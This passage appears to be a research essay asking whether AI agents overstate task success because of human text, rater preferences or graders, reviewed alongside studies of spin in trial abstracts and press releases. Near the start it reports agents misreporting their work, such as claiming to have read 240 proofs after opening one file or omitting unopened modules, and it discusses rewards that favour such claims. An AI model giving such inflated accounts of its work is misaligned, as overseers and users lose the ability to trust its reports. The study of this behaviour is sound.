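# Whether training on human writing teaches models to overstate task success

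## The question and the training stages it concerns

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, run commands and edit code. It often works for a long time without anyone watching, then writes an account of what it did. Many users read only that account, which can badly overstate what the agent accomplished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to vet 240 mathematical proofs. The agent opened one of the files and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

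People do something similar. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a survey of acupuncture trials, gives the example of a study of fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. The study's researchers found no significant difference between real and sham needling, but concluded that the efficacy of acupuncture "seemed underestimated".

Language models learn to write from human text, some of which overstates success, and many are then trained on people's ratings of their answers. An agent that overstates its success may have learned the habit from either source. But training also includes rewards that could produce the same habit without any human example to copy, and telling these possibilities apart takes some care.

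### What counts as overstatement

A success report is anything a person or a model writes about how far a task got and what the writer checked. It can be a single word ("Done") or a ten-page write-up. An overstatement is a success report that gives a better picture of the work than the evidence available to the writer supports, whether through a false claim or an omission. In another of the runs that Smyth and colleagues recorded, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra reviewed the code of a payments service and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the report didn't mention that the model had left 85 of them unopened.

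Failing at a task is different from overstating success. Claude Opus 5, given the same 240 proofs, read 74 of them line by line, reported that number, and named the largest unread group as the main gap in its account, so its report was accurate even though the work was unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that successful work can also come with an inaccurate report.

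The words "evidence open to its author" separate overstatement from honest error. Suppose an engineer runs a test suite, sees it pass and writes "the tests pass". A week later a colleague finds that the suite never touched the faulty function. The engineer's report was still accurate. Had she written "the bug is gone", she would have overstated what her evidence showed, even if the bug did turn out to be gone. Some cases are less clear. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed its changes to the wrong branch of a code repository and wrote "Done", which could be seen as a slip or an overstatement. They count it as an unfaithful report because they apply that label to any claim that the agent's records contradict or fail to establish, and the change had not reached the branch the user wanted.

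Hallucination usually means a made-up statement about the world or a source document, such as a court case that never happened. A reader checks it against the world or the document. Smyth and colleagues contrast this with an agent's claim about its own work, which has to match the agent's own tool records. Because those records are already in the agent's context, ignorance of the world doesn't explain overstatement well, though losing track of a very long record might explain it better.

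Overstatement, unlike lying, does not require an intention to deceive. Research on human reporting also sets intent aside. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) defines spin as reporting strategies that play up a treatment's benefit, or distract from a null result, "whatever their motive". Spin has since come to cover any reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. Some writers on AI use "deception" with similarly little emphasis on motive. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) applies the word to systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. By that standard, an agent that habitually overstates could be deceptive without anything resembling a conscious plan. Establishing a model's intent is very hard, while checking whether it opened a file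 is easy.

### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers cut a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

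−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it in light of everything before. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum; one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If a trial report in the corpus continues with "these results support the use of the drug", then that is the right continuation, whatever happened to the patients.

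Most of this text is human writing. The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with 13.6% academic documents and about 7% program code. Such a mix contains many reports of success, from journal abstracts to company announcements. Developers' judgement also has some influence on the mix. The Olmo team filtered out spam, gave extra weight to science and software, and repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highest.

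The result is a base model, which mostly just continues documents. Given the heading "Summary of changes", it will produce a plausible summary of changes. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data "indiscriminately". Recent base models don't learn only from human writing, though. The web pages the Olmo team trained on run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so chatbots wrote some of them. The team also mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a late phase of base training to prepare the model for the next stage.

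Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic sequence, which begins with fine-tuning on example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the training set or to similar prompts. The model learned to predict those answers token by token, much as it had learned to predict web pages. Human writing therefore shapes the model a second time, now as a direct example of how an assistant should sound. Developers now often have other models write the examples, as the Olmo team did for part of its data, and human habits then reach the new model indirectly. In either case, if nearly every example shows a task that ended well, the model gets little practice in describing one that did not.

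Next come people's preferences. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and records of this kind are preference data. From them OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that takes in an answer and puts out a score r. The standard formula links scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means that the rater should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the recorded choices. The reward model therefore learns whatever swayed the raters, including tone and length, and cannot distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, but the language model still learns the raters' tastes.

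In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying anyone's text. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader was the reward model in Ouyang and colleagues' work, but it can also be a person, a suite of automatic tests or another language model with a marking scheme. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, gives the usual formula for a marking scheme. A judge model evaluates the final answer by giving each item k a score sₖ between 0 and 1, each item has a weight wₖ, and the reward is the weighted average, Σwₖsₖ / Σwₖ.

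In a hypothetical grading scheme, "identifies the fault" has weight 3 and "confirms that the repair works" has weight 1. An agent that finds the fault but admits it never tested its repair scores 0.75. An agent that does the same work but writes that the repair works scores 1, unless the judge checks the claim. The scheme reflects human judgement because people wrote it, but it can reward the false claim even if no one liked that claim or wrote one like it.

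### Three explanations and what they predict

The imitation explanation is that models overstate success because people do so in the text the models learned from. It builds on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of popular misconceptions that introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under a model's training text. Such an answer scores well on the pretraining objective. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a fuller mechanism, in which a base model learns to simulate the many kinds of people and characters in its corpus, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, an agent would describe its work much as a human employee or author would, including any habit of making that work sound better than it is.

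Imitating human writing could lead models to overstate success in two ways. First, people may overstate poor results, and models may copy the overstatement. Second, even if people report accurately, they mostly write reports when they have finished something. True reports of success therefore outnumber reports of failure, and a model that produces the typical report will claim success. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes a similar point about the phrase "I don't know", which people use when they themselves don't know, not when the model doesn't. Likewise, a programmer writes "all tests pass" after watching them pass, but a model may learn the sentence more thoroughly than the condition for using it. Evidence of overstatement in human writing supports only the first explanation.

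Both versions predict that base models already overstate success, before anyone has rated or rewarded an answer. The amount should vary with genre, so a base model should describe the same failed experiment more favorably in a press release than in a bug tracker. Different pretraining text should also change the rate. This is hard to test because base models usually can't complete a long task on their own, but a researcher can give one the log of a failed task and see what report it writes.

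According to the rater explanation, models overstate because human raters prefer confident, complete-sounding answers. A rater comparing two reports may not have the time or means to repeat the work. One report might use hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and include a paragraph on what remains undone, while the other reads as finished. Smyth and colleagues note that if the candid report gets the lower rating, training penalises disclosure rather than just failing to reward it. If this explanation is right, a model should overstate more after preference training than before it, and a reward model should give the rosier of two accounts of identical work a higher score. Calibration, the match between how confident a statement sounds and how often such statements are right, should also worsen, because the model would drop hedges without becoming more accurate.

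According to the grader explanation, models overstate success because reinforcement learning rewards work that only looks finished. In Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". He speculates that its main cause is the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and he does not think it amounts to deliberate sabotage. Smyth and colleagues describe the incentive behind it. On an easy task, an agent may as well do the work and then report it, but as tasks get longer and more tedious, the work takes more effort while claiming success remains easy. They add a variant in which graders never make mistakes. If every training task was easy enough that agents always did what they reported, training did not distinguish "finish the work" from "say that the work is finished", and a model could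 have learned either.

If this explanation is right, models should overstate success more often when their work is hard to check and less often when a program can verify the result. They should also overstate it less when the grader can see the agent's actions as well as its final message. Neither pattern depends on the genre of the pretraining text.

Some of these predictions overlap. The rater explanation also predicts more overstatement on work that is hard to check, because raters have much the same difficulty checking it as graders do. Human authors presumably take more liberties, too, where readers can't check their claims. Finding that overstatement is more common on such work is therefore weaker evidence for the grader explanation than it seems. When the grader is a reward model built from human preferences, the rater and grader explanations differ mainly in whether they attribute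 overstatement to the raters' taste for confident prose or to what the grader couldn't see. Comparisons across training stages separate the explanations better, as do experiments that change one stage while keeping the others fixed.

The three causes can also act together. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. For example, an agent might fail all ten attempts at a task, admit failure in eight, and end the other two with "everything is complete", a phrase it learned in pretraining. If the grader accepts that claim, it will reward those two attempts, and over many rounds of training the false claims will replace the admissions. Without the phrase, the grader would have no false claim to reward, and with a grader that didn't accept it, the model would still use the phrase in only a minority of failures. Removing either cause would therefore prevent most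 of the final problem, so shares of the blame calculated by removing one cause at a time would add up to more than 100%.

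## Spin in research abstracts

The imitation explanation depends on models having read many texts in which people describe failed work as a success. Medical journals are a good place to look for them because the failures are unusually easy to identify. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers choose a primary outcome, the one measurement by which they will judge the treatment. The published article normally includes the result, so a reader can compare it with the researchers' description. The abstract, the short summary at the start of the article, matters especially because doctors often read nothing else.

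### How coders identify spin

Boutron and colleagues set out the usual method for identifying spin in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. They began with trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant, which by convention means that P was 0.05 or more. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. Two people then used a standard form to check each report for spin. The coders judge only whether the write-up fits the result. They don't have to decide whether the treatment works, since a trial can also miss its primary outcome for other reasons, such as having too few patients.

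For example, *Bcl-2 antisense (oblimersen sodium) plus dacarbazine in patients with advanced melanoma* (2006) reports a trial that randomly assigned 771 patients to the chemotherapy drug dacarbazine, either alone or after an infusion of oblimersen, which researchers hoped would make the tumours less resistant to chemotherapy. The primary outcome was overall survival.

The first result in the abstract is that patients who received both drugs lived for a median of 9.0 months, against 7.8 months for the others (P = 0.077). The researchers call this "a trend toward improved survival". Readers can check the number, but "trend" makes a missed target sound like a partial success. Roberts counts this kind of wording as spin in *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports*, a study of cardiology trials.

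Among the secondary outcomes, oblimersen patients went longer before their cancer progressed (2.6 months against 1.6), and more of them responded to treatment (13.5% against 7.5%). Both differences were statistically significant and may have been real benefits, but a trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a significant difference by chance. If a treatment does nothing and researchers make ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one reaches P < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in progression (P < 0.001), but the trial was open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was getting oblimersen, which can affect judgements about whether a cancer has progressed.

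The researchers then report survival for the subgroup of patients whose blood level of the enzyme LDH was not elevated at the start. In this subgroup, median survival was 11.4 months with oblimersen and 9.7 months without it (P = 0.02). In the conclusion, they write that oblimersen "significantly improved multiple clinical outcomes" and increased survival in patients without elevated LDH. They don't mention there that survival in the trial as a whole had not improved significantly.

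Each claim in that conclusion matches a number in the results. The researchers overstated their result by leaving things out, as GPT-5.6-terra did when it didn't mention the modules it hadn't opened. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) grades spin in conclusions as high when the researchers don't acknowledge the missed primary outcome, express no uncertainty and don't call for further trials. The melanoma conclusion meets all three conditions.

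*Dacarbazine with or without oblimersen (a Bcl-2 antisense oligonucleotide) in chemotherapy-naive patients* (2014) tested the subgroup finding directly in a second trial. Researchers gave 314 patients with low-normal LDH dacarbazine plus either oblimersen or a placebo, and this time neither doctors nor patients knew which. Oblimersen made no significant difference to survival or progression. The researchers said so plainly in their conclusion, which made this abstract accurate, unlike the spun abstract from the earlier trial of the same drug.

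Two other common kinds of spin don't appear in the melanoma abstract. One is to report a change within the treated group instead of a difference between groups. Stroke patients often recover some movement whatever therapy they get, so patients who train with a robot may improve significantly while doing no better than patients who train without one. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the main way researchers made ineffective robots look effective.

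The other device is to treat "not significantly different" as "equally effective". To show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate and recruit enough patients to rule out anything larger. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that stopped early and found no significant difference between two drug combinations. Its researchers suggested that the two were comparable, although they had not designed the trial to test that.

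### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues screened 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and analyzed the 72 that met their criteria. They found spin in 18.0% of the titles, 37.5% of the abstracts' results sections and 58.3% of the abstracts' conclusions. In the main text, they found it in 29.2% of results sections, 43.1% of discussions and 50.0% of conclusions. Spin was therefore more common in sections that interpreted the results than in sections that reported them. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the abstracts' conclusions is 46.1% to 69.8%.

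Many later samples gave similar rates. Roberts cites a 2017 systematic review of 35 studies that found spin in a median of 57% of abstracts, rising to 60.5% among trials that missed their primary outcome. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison and colleagues) found spin in 56% of 116 abstracts. It was rare in titles (2%) and most common in conclusions (49.1%). Khan and colleagues found spin in 57% of 93 cardiology abstracts, and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found it in 53% of 66 allergy and immunology abstracts.

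Other samples had much higher or lower rates. Tier and colleagues found spin in 97% of 160 abstracts, while *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) found it in 26% of 119.

Much of that gap comes from what the coders counted. Tier and colleagues used a seven-item checklist. One item required an abstract to mention side effects, and 90% of their abstracts failed it. When a trial had no stated primary outcome, they treated every outcome as primary. Some trials had more than 20, too many to report in a short abstract. Tier and colleagues concede that they may have been too strict. Even so, they found that 77% of the abstracts presented nonsignificant primary results as signs that the treatment worked, which is spin by any of the usual definitions.

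The definition of spin matters just as much in *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, which covers hip and knee replacement. A pilot trial is meant to test whether a larger trial is feasible, so the coders counted any emphasis on the treatment's benefits as spin. By that standard, 88.4% of 147 articles contained spin. Only 27.2% presented nonsignificant or unfeasible results as effective or feasible, which is closer to what other teams measure.

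Rates of spin also depend on which trials a study examines. Muller and colleagues took theirs from journals in the top fifth of their fields, and 91% of the trials were preregistered, so their low rate may not hold for medicine as a whole. Singstock and colleagues included both successful and failed trials. They found spin in 35% of 71 trials: 14 of the 22 that missed their primary outcome (64%), 9 of the 46 that met it (20%), and 2 of the 3 that could not be classified. If they had examined only the failed trials, as is usual, their rate would have been almost twice as high.

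Coders also disagree about what counts as spin. Roberts searched the same six journals as Khan and colleagues, plus four others. The publication years overlapped, and both teams used Boutron's definition. Yet Roberts reports spin in 27.3% of 66 abstracts, less than half of Khan's rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The four extra journals may explain some of it, but a good part probably comes from how readily each team called a sentence misleading.

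Researchers measure agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Khan and colleagues report values between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the section of the article. For Tier and colleagues, kappa was 0.78 on whether an abstract mentioned side effects, which takes little judgement, but only 0.35 on whether the researchers had been too enthusiastic about a nonsignificant result. On one item kappa was only 0.10 even though the coders agreed 92.5% of the time, because the item applied to so few trials that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

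With coders this uncertain, a figure such as "57% of abstracts" is a rough estimate. It is also a percentage of failed trials, though it is easily misread as a percentage of the medical literature. Khan and colleagues began with 229 trials that had a clear primary outcome. Of these, 93 missed it, and 53 of those had spun abstracts, which is 57% of the failed trials but 23% of the whole set. In Roberts's sample, the share of the whole set is 18 out of 194, or 9%. The 23% and 9% are minimums, because neither team looked for spin in successful trials.

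For the imitation explanation, the share among failures matters more, since an agent that has failed at a task is in the same position as a researcher whose trial has failed. But a model can learn to describe failure favorably only from text that also reveals the failure. The melanoma abstract does this by reporting P = 0.077 a few sentences before its upbeat conclusion. In 52.5% of Tier and colleagues' sample, however, the researchers left nonsignificant primary results out of the abstract. Without the full article, such an abstract looks like an ordinary report of success.

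### Accurate abstracts, funding and guidelines

Most spin in conclusions is also fairly mild. Khan and colleagues graded 32% of their abstracts' conclusions as having low spin, meaning that the trial's researchers either acknowledged the missed outcome or expressed uncertainty and called for further trials. Only 5% had high spin. In *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) found more spin in the abstracts of 52 cancer trials that had failed to show that a new treatment was not much worse than the standard one. Of the abstracts' conclusions, 46% had low spin and 15% had high spin, which on their scale includes recommending the new treatment for clinical use.

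A different test also suggests that most researchers report failure clearly. Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, describes 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals, 104 of which missed their primary outcome. OpenAI's GPT-o1 classed only 10 of those 104 as successes based on the conclusion but correctly as failures based on the full abstract. The melanoma trial was one of the 10. Two of the others were merely unclear about which treatment was the new one. This standard is looser than a spin checklist, since a conclusion can make a treatment sound better than it was without hiding that the trial failed.

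In the most prestigious journals, researchers may err in the opposite direction. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined 50 trials with nonsignificant results from four general medical journals. The researchers concluded that one treatment was better in only two abstracts. In 28 they concluded that there was no difference, usually without evidence strong enough to show that. Hemming and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a trial from outside their sample, which compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients. Those who had the real procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 seconds shorter to 42.0 seconds longer. The researchers had hoped for 30 seconds, which is well within that interval, so the trial had not settled the question. They nevertheless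 wrote that the procedure did no more than a placebo.

A model that imitated these researchers would sound too certain but would still report its failures. However, Hemming and colleagues put each conclusion into a single category, and some conclusions they classed as "no difference" might count as unsupported claims of equivalence under another team's rules.

The evidence that commercial interest leads researchers to spin their results is inconsistent. Roberts reports spin in 8 of 19 industry-funded trials and in none of 16 publicly funded ones. Khan and colleagues found no link with funding, and neither did Jellison and colleagues, although only 12 of their trials declared industry money. Ito and colleagues found that the odds of spin were about five times as high where no company had contributed. The 2017 review pooled seven studies and found almost no difference in spin between industry-funded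 and other research.

Singstock and colleagues suggest why trials without company money might contain more spin. In their sample, 81% of trials funded only by companies met their primary outcome, compared with 42% of those that relied on nonprofit funding, so researchers in the second group had more disappointing results to explain. After adjusting for this and other factors, they found that funding no longer predicted spin, while whether the trial had met its primary outcome still did, although the estimate was imprecise. Academics also have a motive to spin their results, since their careers depend on publications and positive results are easier to publish. Filtering company-funded research out of a training corpus would therefore probably leave most of the spin in place.

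Reporting guidelines have improved what researchers disclose more than how they interpret it. CONSORT, the main checklist for reports of trials, has had a version for abstracts since 2008. All four journals in Hemming and colleagues' review endorse CONSORT, and 86% of the abstracts gave the result for each group, the size of the effect, its confidence interval and the P value. Yet the researchers clearly called their result inconclusive in only one of the 50 conclusions.

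Registering a trial in advance, which makes it harder to swap the primary outcome later, has no clear effect on spin either. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, 48% of trials registered in advance had spun conclusions, compared with 65% of unregistered ones. But those groups had only 27 and 26 trials, and Tier and colleagues found no significant difference in a larger sample.

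### Bolder abstracts and fewer hedges

The samples above come mostly from clinical trials. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) covers a much wider range of research, with articles from eight journals in fields from agronomy to the humanities. Thelwall had OpenAI's freely downloadable model GPT-OSS 120B read each full article, identify its main result and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the researchers claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. About 14,000 articles received all three scores.

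In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, where researchers usually describe the limits of their work. The strongest claims were sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. Thelwall worries that paywalls often keep models from the full text, so a model may learn the bold version of a finding without the caveats.

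The study is weaker evidence about human overstatement than its size suggests. A single model did all the rating, and Thelwall didn't compare its scores with human judgements. He argues that he didn't need to, because he wanted to know how a model would read the articles. That is reasonable for his purpose, but people might not notice the same difference in tone. The model also scored all three sections together, with access to the whole article, so it may have partly relied on the general pattern that discussions are cautious. All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI. A strongly worded abstract also isn't necessarily wrong, because the result may justify the wording.

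Academic prose has also grown more confident over time. Hedging words became less frequent in 2,652 articles that the journal *Science* published between 1997 and 2021, according to a count described by Thelwall. The researchers who did the count linked the decline to a more promotional style of science writing. In 2015 Christiaan Vinkers, Joeri Tijdink and Willem Otte searched medical abstracts in PubMed for 25 positive words, such as "novel" and "robust", and found that the share containing them had risen from 2.0% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. The data in both studies end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so people were responsible for these changes. Neither group checked whether the findings justified the stronger language.

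### Failed work that nobody writes up

A literature can mislead readers even if every article in it is accurate, because studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Unpublished failures leave no text for anyone to learn from. This publication bias may help explain why the robot did worse than the alternative on a primary outcome in only 6 of the 160 robot trials that Tier and colleagues collected.

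Null results often go unpublished because researchers never submit them to a journal. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed up 221 social-science experiments that had gone through the same American survey programme, so they knew about the unpublished ones too. Experiments with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most researchers with null results had not written a paper.

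Registered reports suggest what the literature would look like without this selection. For these studies, a journal reviews the research question and methods and commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Selection may not account for the whole difference, because many of the registered reports tried to repeat earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format for claims they already doubt.

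Publication bias matters for the version of the imitation explanation in which people report accurately but mostly write about their successes. Suppose a model has learned from ordinary articles that studies succeed 96% of the time (odds of 24 to 1). It then summarises an ambiguous log containing evidence that is five times as common after failures as after successes. Dividing 24 by 5 gives odds of almost 5 to 1 in favour of success, or a probability of 83%. A model that had learned the 44% rate from registered reports would put the probability at about 14%.

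The effect shrinks as the evidence becomes clearer. If the log contained something a thousand times more common after failures than after successes, even the first model would assign success a probability of only about 2%. Publication bias could therefore lead an agent to describe a doubtful result as a success, but it is a much poorer explanation for Claude Sonnet 5's claim to have read all 240 proofs after opening only one file.

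## Press releases and project status reports

An agent's final message is less like a journal abstract than like a report to a manager, client or funder who asked for the work and may never check it. Software teams write many such reports. Press releases are somewhere in between. They describe research, as abstracts do, but for readers who will probably never open the article. Researchers have compared press releases and status reports with fuller records of the work.

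### From the abstract to the news

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for spin in 70 press releases about randomised trials and in the conclusions of the matching abstracts. The releases came from EurekAlert!, a science news website. Unlike most studies of spin, this one included trials that had met their primary outcome. They found spin in 28 of the abstracts (40%) and 33 of the releases (47%).

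Most of the spin in the releases was already in the researchers' abstracts. Releases contained spin in 26 of the 28 cases where the abstract did, but in only 7 of the 42 where it did not. Releases by press officers were no worse than the others. Yavchitz and colleagues also found news stories about 41 of the trials. Of these trials, 17 had abstracts that contained spin, and for 16 of them both the release and the news story repeated it. The coders agreed only moderately about what counted as spin, with an average kappa of 0.56.

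Yavchitz and colleagues then found that people who read only the press releases judged the treatments more favorably than people who read the full articles. Some assessors read the full article and others read only the press release, and each pair judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those with the full articles considered the treatment beneficial in 38 trials, rated 18 as neutral and advised against the treatment in 14. Those with the releases considered it beneficial in 55, rated only 2 as neutral and advised against it in 13.

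The text of such a release often gives a model no way to detect the problem. In 41% of the releases, the writers gave the main result in words alone, and they mentioned the study's limitations in only 14%.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) measured only the exaggeration that press release writers added to the journal article. The study covered 462 releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice than the article gave, a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations.

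Sumner and colleagues ranked causal claims on a seven-step scale. Saying that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks below saying that it "might increase" the risk, which ranks below saying that it does. They counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the strongest claim in the journal article. This method ignores any exaggeration in the article itself, so they consider their rates underestimates.

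Five years later, Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities had issued in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019). The table gives both sets of results.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated, 2011 | Releases that exaggerated, 2014–15 | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated / other release, 2011 | The same, 2014–15 |
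|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animals, cells or simulations to humans | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The link between press releases and news held up for causal claims and conclusions about humans, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was faulty. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist warned readers not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration because it wasn't in the journal article.

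These studies found that press release writers added exaggeration more often than Yavchitz and colleagues had found. The kind of research examined probably explains much of the difference. Yavchitz and colleagues looked at randomised trials, where researchers can usually justify saying that one thing caused another, so a press officer has no mere correlation to misreport as a cause. Sumner and colleagues looked specifically at studies where that error was possible.

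Exaggeration seems to be less common in press releases from journals than in those from universities. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of German medical news, cites journal rates of 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims, from Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues' *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016).

Similar differences between papers and press releases appear outside medicine. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found more speculation and promises in press releases and news stories than in academic papers. Much of the speculation came from the scientists themselves, according to Leiden University's *Study finds speculations about astrobiology are frequently in quotes of researchers* (2025).

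*Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) compared 61 press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, with the matching abstracts. It found stronger causal wording in 39 of the releases, but its measure was crude. Words such as "associated" scored 0, words such as "risk" scored 1 and words such as "increased" scored 2, and these scores were then averaged. By that rule, the cautious phrase "associated with an increased risk" scores 1, more than the average abstract (0.74) or the average release (0.96). The largest gap between a release and its abstract depends on one scored word in the release and two in the abstract.

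### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

In the 2011 sample, Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference in news coverage between exaggerated releases and the rest. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% got at least one news story, compared with 52% of those without it. The figures were 57% and 50% for exaggerated causal claims, and 50% and 43% for exaggerated conclusions about humans. Press officers might still exaggerate because they expect it to attract journalists.

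That is weak evidence that exaggeration doesn't work. Exaggerated releases did better by about 7 percentage points in all three comparisons, with confidence intervals extending above 20 points. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant differences, but exaggerated releases again did better, by 12, 1 and 9 points. They also describe a Dutch replication with 129 releases, in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). A modest advantage therefore seems quite possible.

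Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that exaggeration attracts coverage, since press officers may exaggerate most when a topic is already newsworthy. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial to get around this problem. Nine British press offices sent them drafts of 312 releases, which the researchers randomly assigned to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlational study. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could accept or reject any suggestion.

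Journalists covered 55% of the releases in the groups due for toned-down claims and 55% of those in the other groups. These equal rates are weak evidence about whether exaggeration affects coverage, because the two sets of releases were almost the same. Of the 144 releases due for toning down, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested changes to the other 59, and the press offices accepted 35. When the releases went out, 91% of the main claims about observational studies were suitably cautious in the groups due for toning down, compared with 82% in the other groups. If an exaggerated claim raised a release's chance of coverage by 20 percentage points, this 9-point gap would change the overall rate by only about 2 points, far too little for the trial to detect.

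The test of added caveats was somewhat better, because 40% of releases ended up with a caveat in the groups where one was suggested, compared with 17% in the other groups. Coverage was 53% in the groups with suggestions and 56% in the others, which was not a significant difference. When Adams and colleagues ignored the random assignment and compared releases by their final wording, those with a caveat got more coverage (66% against 52%). Caveats may have made the research look more credible, or press officers may have taken more care with important studies.

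However, news stories usually repeated the claim without the caveat. Journalists mentioned whether a study could show cause and effect in 20% of stories when the release had mentioned it, and in under 1% when it hadn't. The 312 releases led to 2,257 news stories, about seven each, so a bold claim in one release can appear in a training corpus many times in slightly different words.

Press officers can also change their habits within a few years. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of the nine offices' releases on observational studies included a caveat about cause and effect. More than 30% of the drafts they sent to Adams and colleagues included one before anyone had suggested it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study appeared, but says the timing could be a coincidence.

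The fall in animal studies presented as human ones, from 36% to 21%, may be due specifically to an agreement, signed by many British universities, to be open about animal research, including in their press releases. Before the agreement, press officers had another reason to leave out the animals, besides making the science sound better.

### Status reports on software projects

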